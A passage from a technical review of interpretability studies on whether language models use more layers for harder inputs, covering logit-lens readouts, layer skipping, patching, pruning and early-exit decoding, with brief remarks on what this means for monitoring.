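| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
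| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Selecting by DTR never did worse than the full vote and used about half as many tokens. This suggests more strongly than the correlations do that DTR carries some information about which answers to trust.

The gains are small, though. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a two-point improvement for GPT-OSS-120B is less than one problem, averaged over ten trials. Another table in the same paper gives the full vote a score of 90.0 on this benchmark instead of 92.7, a difference larger than the gain. The comparison also leaves out a vote among a random half of the answers, which would take about the same compute. Halving the number of voters often changes the result of a majority vote very little, so much of the saving may have nothing to do with DTR.

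It is also odd that the first 50 tokens are enough. In both printed solutions, the opening only restates the problem and starts to set up coordinates. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7 percent with DTR computed from the first 50 tokens, 92.0 percent with the first 100, and 94.0 percent with the whole answer. Chen and colleagues chose 50 based on this test and then reported results on the same benchmark. If the early score does help, it probably reflects something about how an answer begins, since the model has not yet reached the difficult steps.

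### Which tokens settle late

Late settling might still mark the important moments in a solution. Chen and colleagues map one answer in which words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while results after "+" or "=" and the final answer settle late. The number 13 settles earlier each time the model repeats it. This fits the idea that late settling marks fresh computation, but it is only one example.

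Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, counted the tokens that settled in the deep range in three open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models solved 200 problems in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. Between 46 and 76 percent of all tokens settled in the deep range, and most of these were spaces, punctuation and function words. Because so many tokens settle there, deep settling is of little use for finding the steps that matter.

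These shares are far above the 14 and 19 percent in the two solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, but the models and the rules for counting a token as deep both differ. Yauw and colleagues used the same threshold and deep range as Chen and colleagues, but they required the divergence to stay below the threshold, so tokens whose divergence falls below it early and then rises again also count as deep. The study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this change.

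Yauw and colleagues looked for tokens that matter for the answer by measuring how strongly the final stream at each token depends statistically on the correct answer, then selecting the tokens with extreme values. Only 1 to 3 percent of tokens qualified, typically words such as "So", "Wait" and "First". Depending on the model and the area, 63 to 94 percent of these tokens were also deep, which Yauw and colleagues take as evidence that the important tokens lie within the deep ones. This overlap is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because a token picked at random would be deep about half the time or more. Fewer than one in ten deep tokens was relevant to the answer.

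The selection of important tokens is unreliable. When the models solved the same mathematics problem three times, on average only 9 to 28 percent of the selected tokens recurred in all three attempts. For the smallest model, the method selected no tokens in any of the 200 logic problems.

The finding that most deep tokens are function words and punctuation is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that these settle first, because such tokens are so common. If a text has 700 of them, half of which settle late, and 300 content words, 80 percent of which do, then the late tokens are 350 function words and punctuation marks and 240 content words, even though a content word is more likely to settle late. The studies also use different lenses and different rules for deciding when a prediction has settled. A comma that becomes the top prediction early but gains confidence late has a low prediction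 depth and a high settling depth.

### When multiple-choice answers become fixed

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to compare subjects, because the model always picks from the same few letters. Gupta and colleagues found that models handle them in two stages. In the first half of the network, the valid options rise to the top of the readout. In the second half, their order changes until the final answer ranks first.

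They confirmed this without a lens by copying the stream from a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", into the same layer of a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the stream in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in the later layers.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for the layer at which a model's choice becomes fixed. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets, cut each question down to four options, and used the logit lens to rank the four letters at every layer. They report the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most. The table gives this layer for each model, along with final accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and SuperGPQA, which is at graduate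 level.

| Model | Layers in total | Layer on the other three datasets | Layer on SuperGPQA | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy on SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 25 | 25 | 86% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 | 23 | 80% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20 | 20 | 76% | 37% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | 32 | 33 | 72% | 41% |

In Qwen and Mistral, predictions settle at the same layer for everyday and graduate questions, despite large differences in accuracy. The layer moves by one in Granite and by five in Llama. Llama's five-layer shift may be due to chance in a small sample, because its accuracy on SuperGPQA was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the layer moved back to 18 after extra training on similar questions. Using three or five options instead of four did not change the layer in either of the two models tested.

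In Qwen, the dataset averages can hide only small differences between questions. At layer 24, the eventual answer had an average rank between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with 2.5 by chance. At layer 25, the average was between 1.01 and 1.09. Since no rank can be lower than 1, the eventual answer already ranked first for at least 91 of the 100 questions in each dataset.

The pattern is less clear in Llama. At layer 18, the average rank was 1.42 on QASC, a dataset of science questions, and 1.97 on the harder MMLU-Pro. More of the hard questions were therefore still undecided at that layer, and their answers may well have settled later. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after the fixed point with little loss of accuracy on such tasks. That looks reasonable for Qwen with letter options, but Llama gained another 14 to 17 points of accuracy after layer 18 on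 the three datasets where that layer was its fixed point.

The fixed layer may also be where the model turns an earlier choice into a letter. Ma and colleagues' SimLens recovered answers to multiple-choice questions several layers before the logit lens did. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the letters with Roman numerals in the same QASC questions, Qwen's layer stayed at 25. Its accuracy at that layer fell from 70 to 57 percent, and later layers raised it to 77 percent. The questions tested the same science, so the labels alone changed how much of the answer was readable at layer 25.

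### Difficulty at a single layer

Even if predictions don't reliably settle later on harder questions, a model's internal states may still differ between hard and easy questions in other ways. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* at one fixed layer, about three quarters of the way up each model. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 86 problems from the MATH collection, 43 from the easiest of its five levels and 43 from the hardest. Each model wrote three solutions per problem, with at most 1,200 tokens each.

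They recorded the stream at the chosen layer for every token, which gives one point per token in a space with as many dimensions as the stream. They then asked how many directions the points spread out in. With h_t for the stream at token t, m for the average over the solution's n tokens and C for the covariance matrix,

C = (1/n) Σ_t (h_t − m)(h_t − m)ᵀ

The eigenvalues ν_1 ≥ ν_2 ≥ … of C give the amount of variation along each of its main directions. The effective dimension is the number of directions needed to account for a set share of the total, here 95 percent:

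d = the smallest k such that (ν_1 + … + ν_k) / (ν_1 + ν_2 + …) ≥ 0.95

For example, if the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first two account for 90 percent and the first three for 96 percent, so d is 3.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effective dimension averaged 155 for easy problems and 285 for hard ones. A classifier that used only the effective dimension, at shares of 90, 95 and 99 percent, separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of 0.90 in the smallest model, 0.94 in the middle one and 0.96 in the largest. The largest model got 48 percent of its solutions to the hard problems right, so the measure wasn't just detecting problems beyond the model's ability.

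The results were nearly the same at layers about halfway and nine tenths of the way up the network. How much the stream varies from one token to the next can therefore reflect difficulty throughout the upper half. This measure doesn't depend on when a prediction settles, and a model could show the same difference even if it used the same depth on every token.

Masoomi and colleagues also predicted whether a solution would be correct, using simple features of the same points, such as their average position and the average distance from one token to the next. On full solutions by the largest model, these features from a single layer reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for Chain-of-Embedding, an earlier method that summarises how the stream changes from layer to layer. With only the first fifth of each solution, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. The comparison is slightly uneven because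 the single-layer features went into a classifier trained on labelled solutions, while Chain-of-Embedding applies a fixed formula. Still, a monitor with access to the stream could use a classifier trained this way, and here it would not have needed to compare layers.

The main weakness of the difficulty result is again solution length. The points from a solution of n tokens can spread out in at most n − 1 directions, so a short solution can't have a high effective dimension, and hard problems tend to get longer solutions. In the largest model, 16 percent of the solutions to hard problems reached the token limit, compared with none of the solutions to easy problems. Masoomi and colleagues showed that the difference in effective dimension remains when the cut-off solutions are excluded, but excluding them doesn't make the remaining solutions equally long. Looking at only the first fifth of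 each solution doesn't equalize length either, because a fifth of a long solution is longer than a fifth of a short one.

The only test with a fixed number of tokens was for predicting correctness, where the AUROC after 64 tokens was between 0.80 and 0.88. A second measure of spread, which gives little weight to the many small directions and so should depend less on length, was also higher for hard problems in all three models. This suggests that length doesn't explain all of the separation between hard and easy problems. Comparing them over the same number of tokens would show how much of it remains.

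## What skipping, erasing and swapping layer states shows

Researchers measure needed depth, rather than readable depth, by changing something inside the network during a forward pass and observing the effect on later layers and the output. The dispute over whether ordinary models use more depth on harder problems centres on experiments like these.

### Three interventions

The simplest intervention skips a layer. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally and record the stream h_l at every layer. They run the same prompt again, copy the stream past one layer unchanged, and record the new stream k_l. Later layers now receive a different input, so they may add something different. For each later layer, the relative change in what it adds is

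change = ‖(h_{l+1} − h_l) − (k_{l+1} − k_l)‖ / ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference is (0, 3), so the change is 3/5, or 0.6. A change near 0 means that the later layer does the same thing whether or not the skipped layer ran.

In a variant, Csordás and colleagues skip the layer for all tokens up to a chosen position in the text and measure the change only in the tokens after it. If nothing changes there, the later tokens did not use what the layer computed for the earlier ones.

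Erasing a token's state tests how far into the network the model's output still depends on it. At a chosen layer, researchers replace one token's stream with an average over many tokens and texts, which carries no information about that token. All other tokens keep their streams, and the remaining layers run as usual. If erasing the "7" in a sum after layer 20 changes the answer, but erasing it after layer 40 doesn't, the model finished reading information from that position somewhere between layers 20 and 40.

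Patching copies a state from one prompt into another. Curth and colleagues pair a family story with a version in which one relation differs, such as "father" instead of "brother". They run the changed story, but at one layer and one token they insert the stream from the original story. Let g be the output score of the model's original answer minus the score of its new answer. Then

recovery = (g_patched − g_changed) / (g_original − g_changed)

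with negative values set to 0. If g is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Comparing patches at two positions shows where the information is at each layer. Patching the changed word restores the original answer in the layers before other tokens have collected the word's information. Patching the last token restores it once the information has arrived there. In some layers between these stages, neither patch may work well because the information is spread over several tokens. The more such layers there are, the more depth the model is using to combine information from different parts of the story.

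All three interventions can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, so a large effect may be partly due to the disturbance itself.

### What the later layers contribute

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, but affected the prediction of the current token about as much. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and computes little that later tokens reuse.

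Layers in the second half also add less relative to the stream, with a sharp drop measured near the middle. The design alone would produce only a gradual decline, because the stream grows as layers add to it, and an addition of the same size then makes less difference.

The direction of the additions changes at about the same point. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Through most of the first half, the similarity between a layer's addition and the stream tends to be negative, which suggests that the layer is erasing something. In the second half it is positive, so the layers mostly strengthen what is already there.

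Two things limit what we can conclude from the weak effect on later tokens. First, the effect is weak partly because of the architecture. What layer 75 computes for one token can reach later tokens only through their layers 76 to 80, so it has few chances to influence them. Second, the test reruns a fixed text, so it misses any effect that late layers have on the rest of an answer by changing which token the model picks next.

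The pattern also appeared in the other Llama 3.1 models and in two sizes of Qwen 3, and the conference version by Csordás and colleagues adds a third family, OLMo 2. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly built on one another across tokens, and the model began to combine information from different tokens only around layer 40. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the skip test to protein sequence models. Late layers had weak effects in those too, though less clearly in ESM3, so the division between the two halves probably doesn't come from anything particular to language.

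Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. Using Qwen 2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers, they trained linear maps to predict the stream at each layer of the larger model from the stream at each layer of the smaller one. The best match was usually the layer at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the deeper model does the same work in smaller steps. They compared only one pair of models, but the result fits the view that many layers are redundant or make small incremental updates, a view that *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds across earlier research.

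### The depth score

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduce the skip test to one number. The importance e_l of layer l is the average effect of skipping it on all the layers after it, measured at later tokens. The depth score is the average layer index, weighted by importance:

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l

The table applies the formula to an invented network with four layers.

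| Layer | Importance, easy problem | Importance, hard problem A | Importance, hard problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth score | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

For the easy problem, the score is (1×1 + 2×4 + 3×4 + 4×1)/10 = 2.5. Problem A relies more on the last layer, which raises the score to 2.9. Problem B relies on all four layers equally, but its score is also 2.5. The depth score therefore rises when later layers matter more, but stays the same when more layers matter if the increase is equal on both sides of the network's middle.

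Csordás and colleagues computed the score for the five difficulty levels of MATH and for questions from MQuAKE, a dataset in which each question chains up to four facts. They used 20 random examples for each level and each number of facts. The score stayed flat across difficulty levels and numbers of facts for Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 3.

Erasing tokens gave a similar result. In the Llama models, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem stopped mattering at about the middle of the network. The Qwen models needed the numbers for more layers, but they also didn't need the numbers for later steps any longer than those for earlier ones. If a model worked through the steps in order from layer to layer, it would need the numbers for the last step until a later layer than those for the first. The results were less clear for questions that chain two facts.

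### Models trained only on mathematics

Csordás and colleagues found an exception in small models, with 244 million parameters, that they trained from scratch on only arithmetic problems. Some were standard transformers and others reused the same layers several times. All of them used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the effect was stronger in the models that reused layers.

A language model normally learns to predict every token, including the text of the question, which is largely unpredictable. When Csordás and colleagues instead trained models to predict only the answers, the models used more of their layers to process the answer. They also did better on problems longer than those in training. On long multiplications and divisions, accuracy rose from 41 to 48 percent for the standard transformer and from 36 to 63 percent for the model that reuses layers. Csordás and colleagues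 suggest that a model has more layers free for calculation when it doesn't have to represent the uncertainty of the question.

This suggests that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent adaptive depth, and that ordinary training on text may discourage it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from inspecting erasure results for four examples by hand. Training an existing model on the same arithmetic had a much smaller effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, the later layers at first seemed to become more important, but the change was almost entirely limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

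### Effective depth across models and benchmarks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 28 to 64 layers. They define effective depth as the point where a network switches from computing new features to refining its prediction, and locate it in three ways. The first takes the layer where the average cosine similarity between the layers' additions and the stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens. The second takes the layer where the readout's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the third takes the layer where the readout's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30 percent.

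The benchmarks were HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K, and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The table gives the four base models' effective depth, measured by cosine similarity, as a share of their total depth.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
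| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Larger models have more effective layers, but the share of layers that are effective stays roughly the same. Hu and colleagues conclude that this share doesn't depend on task difficulty either.

By the cosine measure, 7 of the 12 models had a greater effective depth on AIME than on HellaSwag, by one to four layers, and none had a smaller one. But GSM8K and AIME are both mathematics benchmarks, and although AIME is much harder, effective depth rose from GSM8K to AIME in only three models, fell in four and stayed the same in five. The small rise from HellaSwag to AIME may therefore reflect the change from everyday text to mathematics rather than the difference in difficulty.

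Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth per token than their base models. Hu and colleagues compared the four base models with versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, the switch came at layers 16, 16, 30 and 46 in the base models and at 17, 16, 30 and 46 in the reasoning versions, by the cosine measure. The reasoning versions probably do better on hard problems because they write more, rather than because they do more work in each pass.

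Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are rough. For the smallest reasoning model, the KL version put the switch at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two benchmarks. None of the three measures involves an intervention, so they describe only the direction of updates and readable depth. Hu and colleagues also skipped layers and erased tokens, and saw the same division between the two halves of the network.

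### Stories with a counted number of steps

Curth and colleagues studied the same question with their family stories. Each story ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model must supply one of 14 relation words as the next token. They used 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops, and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from five model families.

They first applied the logit lens at the last token. In every model, the readout gave relation words a very high probability from about two thirds of the way up the network. In most of the smaller models, these words appeared at the same layer for short and long stories. In the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, both the probability of relation words and the accuracy of the top token began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The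 probability of relation words includes both right and wrong ones, so more wrong answers on long stories don't fully explain the delay.

An answer that could be read from a middle layer did not always reach the output. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the readout was right for up to 50 percent of the 10-hop stories at middle layers, but only 10 percent at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on.

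The patching tests covered a subset of the models, with up to 30 stories per setting. In longer stories, information generally began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier when the original story contained only brothers and sisters, but not when the story had a mix of relations. In mixed stories, longer chains therefore took up more layers because the models started combining information sooner, not because they finished later. GPT-2 Large was an exception and took in the information later for longer stories.

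Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited. One weakness is that stories with more hops are also longer, since every sentence adds a step, so some of the difference could come from the number of sentences or names. Padding a 2-hop story with irrelevant facts until it is as long as a 10-hop story would separate the effect of length from the effect of hops.

### Fine-tuning on the stories

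The results were clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a thousand such stories. They used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the model, and LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices, here only in the attention parts. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person3" in random order to prevent the models from memorising families.

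With both methods, the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. Patching showed that both kinds of model used more depth for longer stories, starting to combine information in earlier layers and finishing in later ones. Models with full fine-tuning used many more layers for this overall.

After full fine-tuning, the logit lens showed accuracy rising at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. But after LoRA, the answer became readable at about the same layer for every story length. Using only the lens, Curth and colleagues would have missed the adaptive depth that patching detects in the LoRA models.

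Full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general ability to predict text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 15.6 before training, 15.7 after LoRA and more than 1,000 after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models, unlike the LoRA models, also got worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth for the lengths it trained on has no depth left for longer ones.

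The clearest evidence of adaptive depth therefore comes from models that can do only the task being tested. A general model has to use its early layers for tasks such as assembling words from fragments, so it may be less free to use them for hard problems.

### Why the results disagree

One difference is that answers to MATH problems are worked solutions, while the family stories don't allow written steps. A harder MATH problem may therefore need more steps but no more depth per token. Most tokens in a worked solution are also easy, so averaging over all of them dilutes any difference at the few hard ones, just as easy tokens lower the DTR.

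This doesn't explain the flat result on MQuAKE, where answers are short. But the number of facts in a question may be a poor guide to the number of steps a model takes. To answer a question about the birthplace of a famous play's author, a person might first recall the author and then the birthplace, but a model may have seen the play and the birthplace together so often that it needs no intermediate step.

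In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this on MQuAKE itself. They copied the stream from one token into a placeholder in a separate prompt and had the model put its content into words. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate fact became readable at the question's subject, at layer 5.6. On two-fact questions, the final answer became readable later, at layer 10.1. Readings from such early layers are noisy, but the order stayed the same after they filtered out doubtful ones. Nothing like this can help with an invented family, because the model has never seen it.

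Hu and colleagues compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, which differ in subject, style and length as well as difficulty. Any of these differences could affect depth, and their effects could also cancel out.

Small samples make it harder to find a difference. Suppose depth scores for single problems have a standard deviation of 4 layers. With 20 problems per level, the average scores of two levels would have to differ by about 2.5 layers to pass the usual 5 percent significance test. A flat line from 20 problems per level can therefore rule out a large shift but not one of a layer or two. The patching results, with up to 30 stories per setting, are not much more precise.

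The choice of measure also matters. Curth and colleagues found that fine-tuned models start earlier and finish later on long stories. The depth score could miss this completely, as it does for problem B in the table. If a pretrained model only starts earlier, the score could fall.

Curth and colleagues also applied some of the earlier measures to their own stories, tracking the relative size of each layer's addition and its cosine similarity to the stream. In pretrained models, these measures differed only slightly and inconsistently between short and long stories, so a better-controlled task was not enough to produce a clear effect on them. Averaging over tokens doesn't fully explain this either, because the additions in some middle and later layers were slightly larger for long stories when averaged over all tokens, but not at the last token alone.

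Despite their different conclusions, both sides find at most weak adaptation to difficulty in pretrained models and more in models trained narrowly on a task with countable steps. They differ on whether fine-tuning an existing model is enough to strengthen this adaptation. Csordás and colleagues saw little change after updating every weight of Llama 3.2 3B, whereas Curth and colleagues saw a large change in older and mostly smaller models. Curth and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, which may have overwritten more of what the models had learned before. Nobody has shown strong adaptation to difficulty in a model that keeps its general abilities, so a monitor for such a model can't rely on harder inputs using more of the model's depth.

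### Layers that seem idle on average

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers whose output was very similar to their input, then briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half its layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as any layers were removed, so the MMLU result alone doesn't show that those layers were useless.

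Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which was catastrophic. From these and other tests, Lad and colleagues propose that the network works in four stages. It first assembles fragments into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the output distribution. They add that the stages overlap and describe averages, and that some kinds of token may be processed differently.

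A small average effect can still matter a lot for a long answer. If deleting a layer changes 5 percent of tokens independently, a 100-token solution has less than a 1 percent chance of staying the same. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and found that its MMLU score fell slowly while its AIME 2024 score dropped to near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The effect of removing one layer is less certain. In one of the paper's tests, performance on AIME collapsed, but in another the model mostly kept its ability to benefit from longer reasoning until it lost two or three layers.

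Accumulated errors are not the only cause. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming, while summarisation stayed mostly stable. The critical layers differed between models. The researchers also gave pruned models 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing layers near the middle substantially reduced accuracy even though the model had generated no earlier steps that could contain errors. Arithmetic therefore depends on those layers more than summarisation does.

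The layers a model can do without may also differ between problems of the same kind. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched separately for each mathematics problem for a sequence of layers that gives the right answer, where layers could be skipped or repeated. For 71.9 percent of the problems that four models already solved, they found a sequence shorter than the full network. They also found shorter sequences that corrected 34 percent of the wrong answers. If one problem doesn't need layers 10 and 11 and another doesn't need layers 20 and 21, each can be solved with fewer layers, but permanently deleting any of the four may hurt the model's performance on one of the problems.

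In three of the four models, harder problems more often needed skipped or repeated layers. But the search tries many layer sequences and checks each against the known answer, so some of its successes are probably luck. On the hardest problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 1.3 to 41.8 percent, which is hard to believe as a measure of the model's ability. The search also can't choose layers for a new problem, because it needs the correct answer.

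## Ordinary networks that stop early or skip layers

Engineers can modify an ordinary transformer to run fewer layers for some tokens. They do this mainly to save computation, but it also lets them log how many layers ran for each token. How well that count reflects an input's difficulty depends on the rule for stopping early or skipping layers.

### Early exit, step by step

The simplest design is early exit. In Kaplan's version, a 28-layer model handles each new token as follows:

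1. It runs layers 1 to 14.
2. A trained readout, much like a tuned lens, turns the stream after layer 14 into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the model emits that token and skips layers 15 to 28. Otherwise it runs the remaining layers and uses the normal prediction.
4. After an early exit, the system fills in the states that later tokens will need from the skipped layers.

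The last step is necessary because of attention. At every layer, attention computes and stores two vectors from a token's stream, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to determine how much of each value to take in. A token that stopped at layer 14 has no keys or values for layers 15 to 28. Kaplan's system makes substitutes by feeding the layer-14 stream into the key and value matrices of each skipped layer, as if the layers in between had added nothing. The substitutes are approximate, so they pass errors on to later tokens.

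The test in step 3 can look for stability instead of confidence. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method for text classifiers, PABEE, which stops once the predictions stop changing. Kaplan found that checking whether the stream itself has stopped changing doesn't work, although it would take less compute because it doesn't require the output head. The similarity between neighbouring layers' streams had a rank correlation of only −0.12 to 0.11 with whether the early token was acceptable. A simple classifier trained on the stream had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for the readout's confidence.

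A model that stops early must still be able to run the remaining layers. When Kaplan made a 24-layer model emit every token from layer 12, the text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens. Each bad token became part of the context for the next one, and the readout had been trained only on text that the full model generated.

Schuster and colleagues established this kind of confidence test in 2022 with CALM. According to Kaplan, CALM measures confidence for each token and compares it with a calibrated threshold. CALM was built for encoder-decoder models, which process the input with one stack of layers and generate the output with another. In 2024, Elhoushi and colleagues brought early exit to single-stack models with LayerSkip. It retrains the model while randomly leaving out layers, so that predictions are easier to read out from the middle layers.

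LayerSkip also has the full model check the tokens it predicts at early layers. In *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) tested LayerSkip without this check on Llama 3 8B, dropping the last 4 of 32 layers. Accuracy fell only from 67.3 to 65.9 percent on MMLU, where the answer is a single token, but from 67.9 to 0.4 percent on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution.

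### Setting the threshold for a deployment

Kaplan mainly wanted to know how much an operator gains from knowing which requests a system will receive. He collected 60 requests of each of seven kinds. For each kind, he found the lowest threshold at which at least 90 percent of the early tokens were among those the full model rated likely. The table shows the results for four of these kinds, using the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

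| Kind of request | Threshold it needs | Early tokens at its own threshold | Early tokens at a common threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

If the kind of request isn't known in advance, a system has to use the strictest threshold for every request. Tailoring the threshold to each kind of request raised the share of tokens that stopped early by up to 59 percentage points across three models. Fitting a separate readout to each kind gained almost nothing over fitting one readout to several kinds.

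The Chinese and English requests covered the same 60 topics, and most of the gap between 7.6 and 21.8 percent comes from using different thresholds for the two languages. At the common threshold the shares were 7.6 and 9.1 percent, and in a larger model with a threshold of 0.85 for both, they were 27 and 26 percent. Chinese needed a stricter threshold because the readout was about as confident in Chinese as in English but less often right. The executed depth that a monitor would log therefore depends partly on how the operator calibrated the system.

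An early exit also doesn't show how much depth would have been enough. Arithmetic had the highest share of tokens that exited early, yet Kaplan found that early exit ruined most of the arithmetic answers. A stricter threshold helped some models much more than others. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.85 increased correct answers from 12 to 34 out of 60 in a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 10 to 11 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

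### Smaller gains in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked whether newer models still suit early exit. They used the logit lens to measure how similar each middle layer's scores were to the final ones. For layer l of L, they combine this similarity S_l, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the share of layers that an exit would save:

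A_l = S_l^α × ((L − l)/L)^(1−α)

Here α sets how much weight similarity gets. A model's suitability score is the average of A_l over all layers but the last.

They also tested an exit rule that was given the final scores in advance. It stopped each token at the first layer whose scores were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold to save as many layers as possible while losing at most about 5 points of accuracy.

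| Model | Suitability score | Layers saved on MMLU | Layers saved on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama 2 7B could save about 1.5 of its 32 layers per token on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B could save only about 0.06. Wei and colleagues think better training recipes leave fewer redundant layers. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final layer during training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B also came to resemble its final output at a later layer than the base version did. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family.

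The decline is uneven, though. Qwen3 8B scored much higher than Qwen2 7B, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models in the study, scored highest. Savings could also exceed those in the table, which Wei and colleagues take to be an upper bound. A rule with access to the final scores could stop at the first layer whose top token matches the final one. This would leave every answer unchanged, because the tests always picked the top token, and it would save layers whenever the final token already ranked first at an earlier layer.

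A low similarity may also mean only that the output head can't decode the middle layers. In a small Qwen2.5 model, Kaplan got acceptable tokens from the middle layer at most 1.4 percent of the time with the output head alone, but 61 to 78 percent of the time with a trained matrix in front of it. Retraining with LayerSkip also raised the score of Llama 3 8B from 0.46 to 0.54. The study therefore shows that early exit without extra training works poorly on many recent models, but not that these models need more of their layers.

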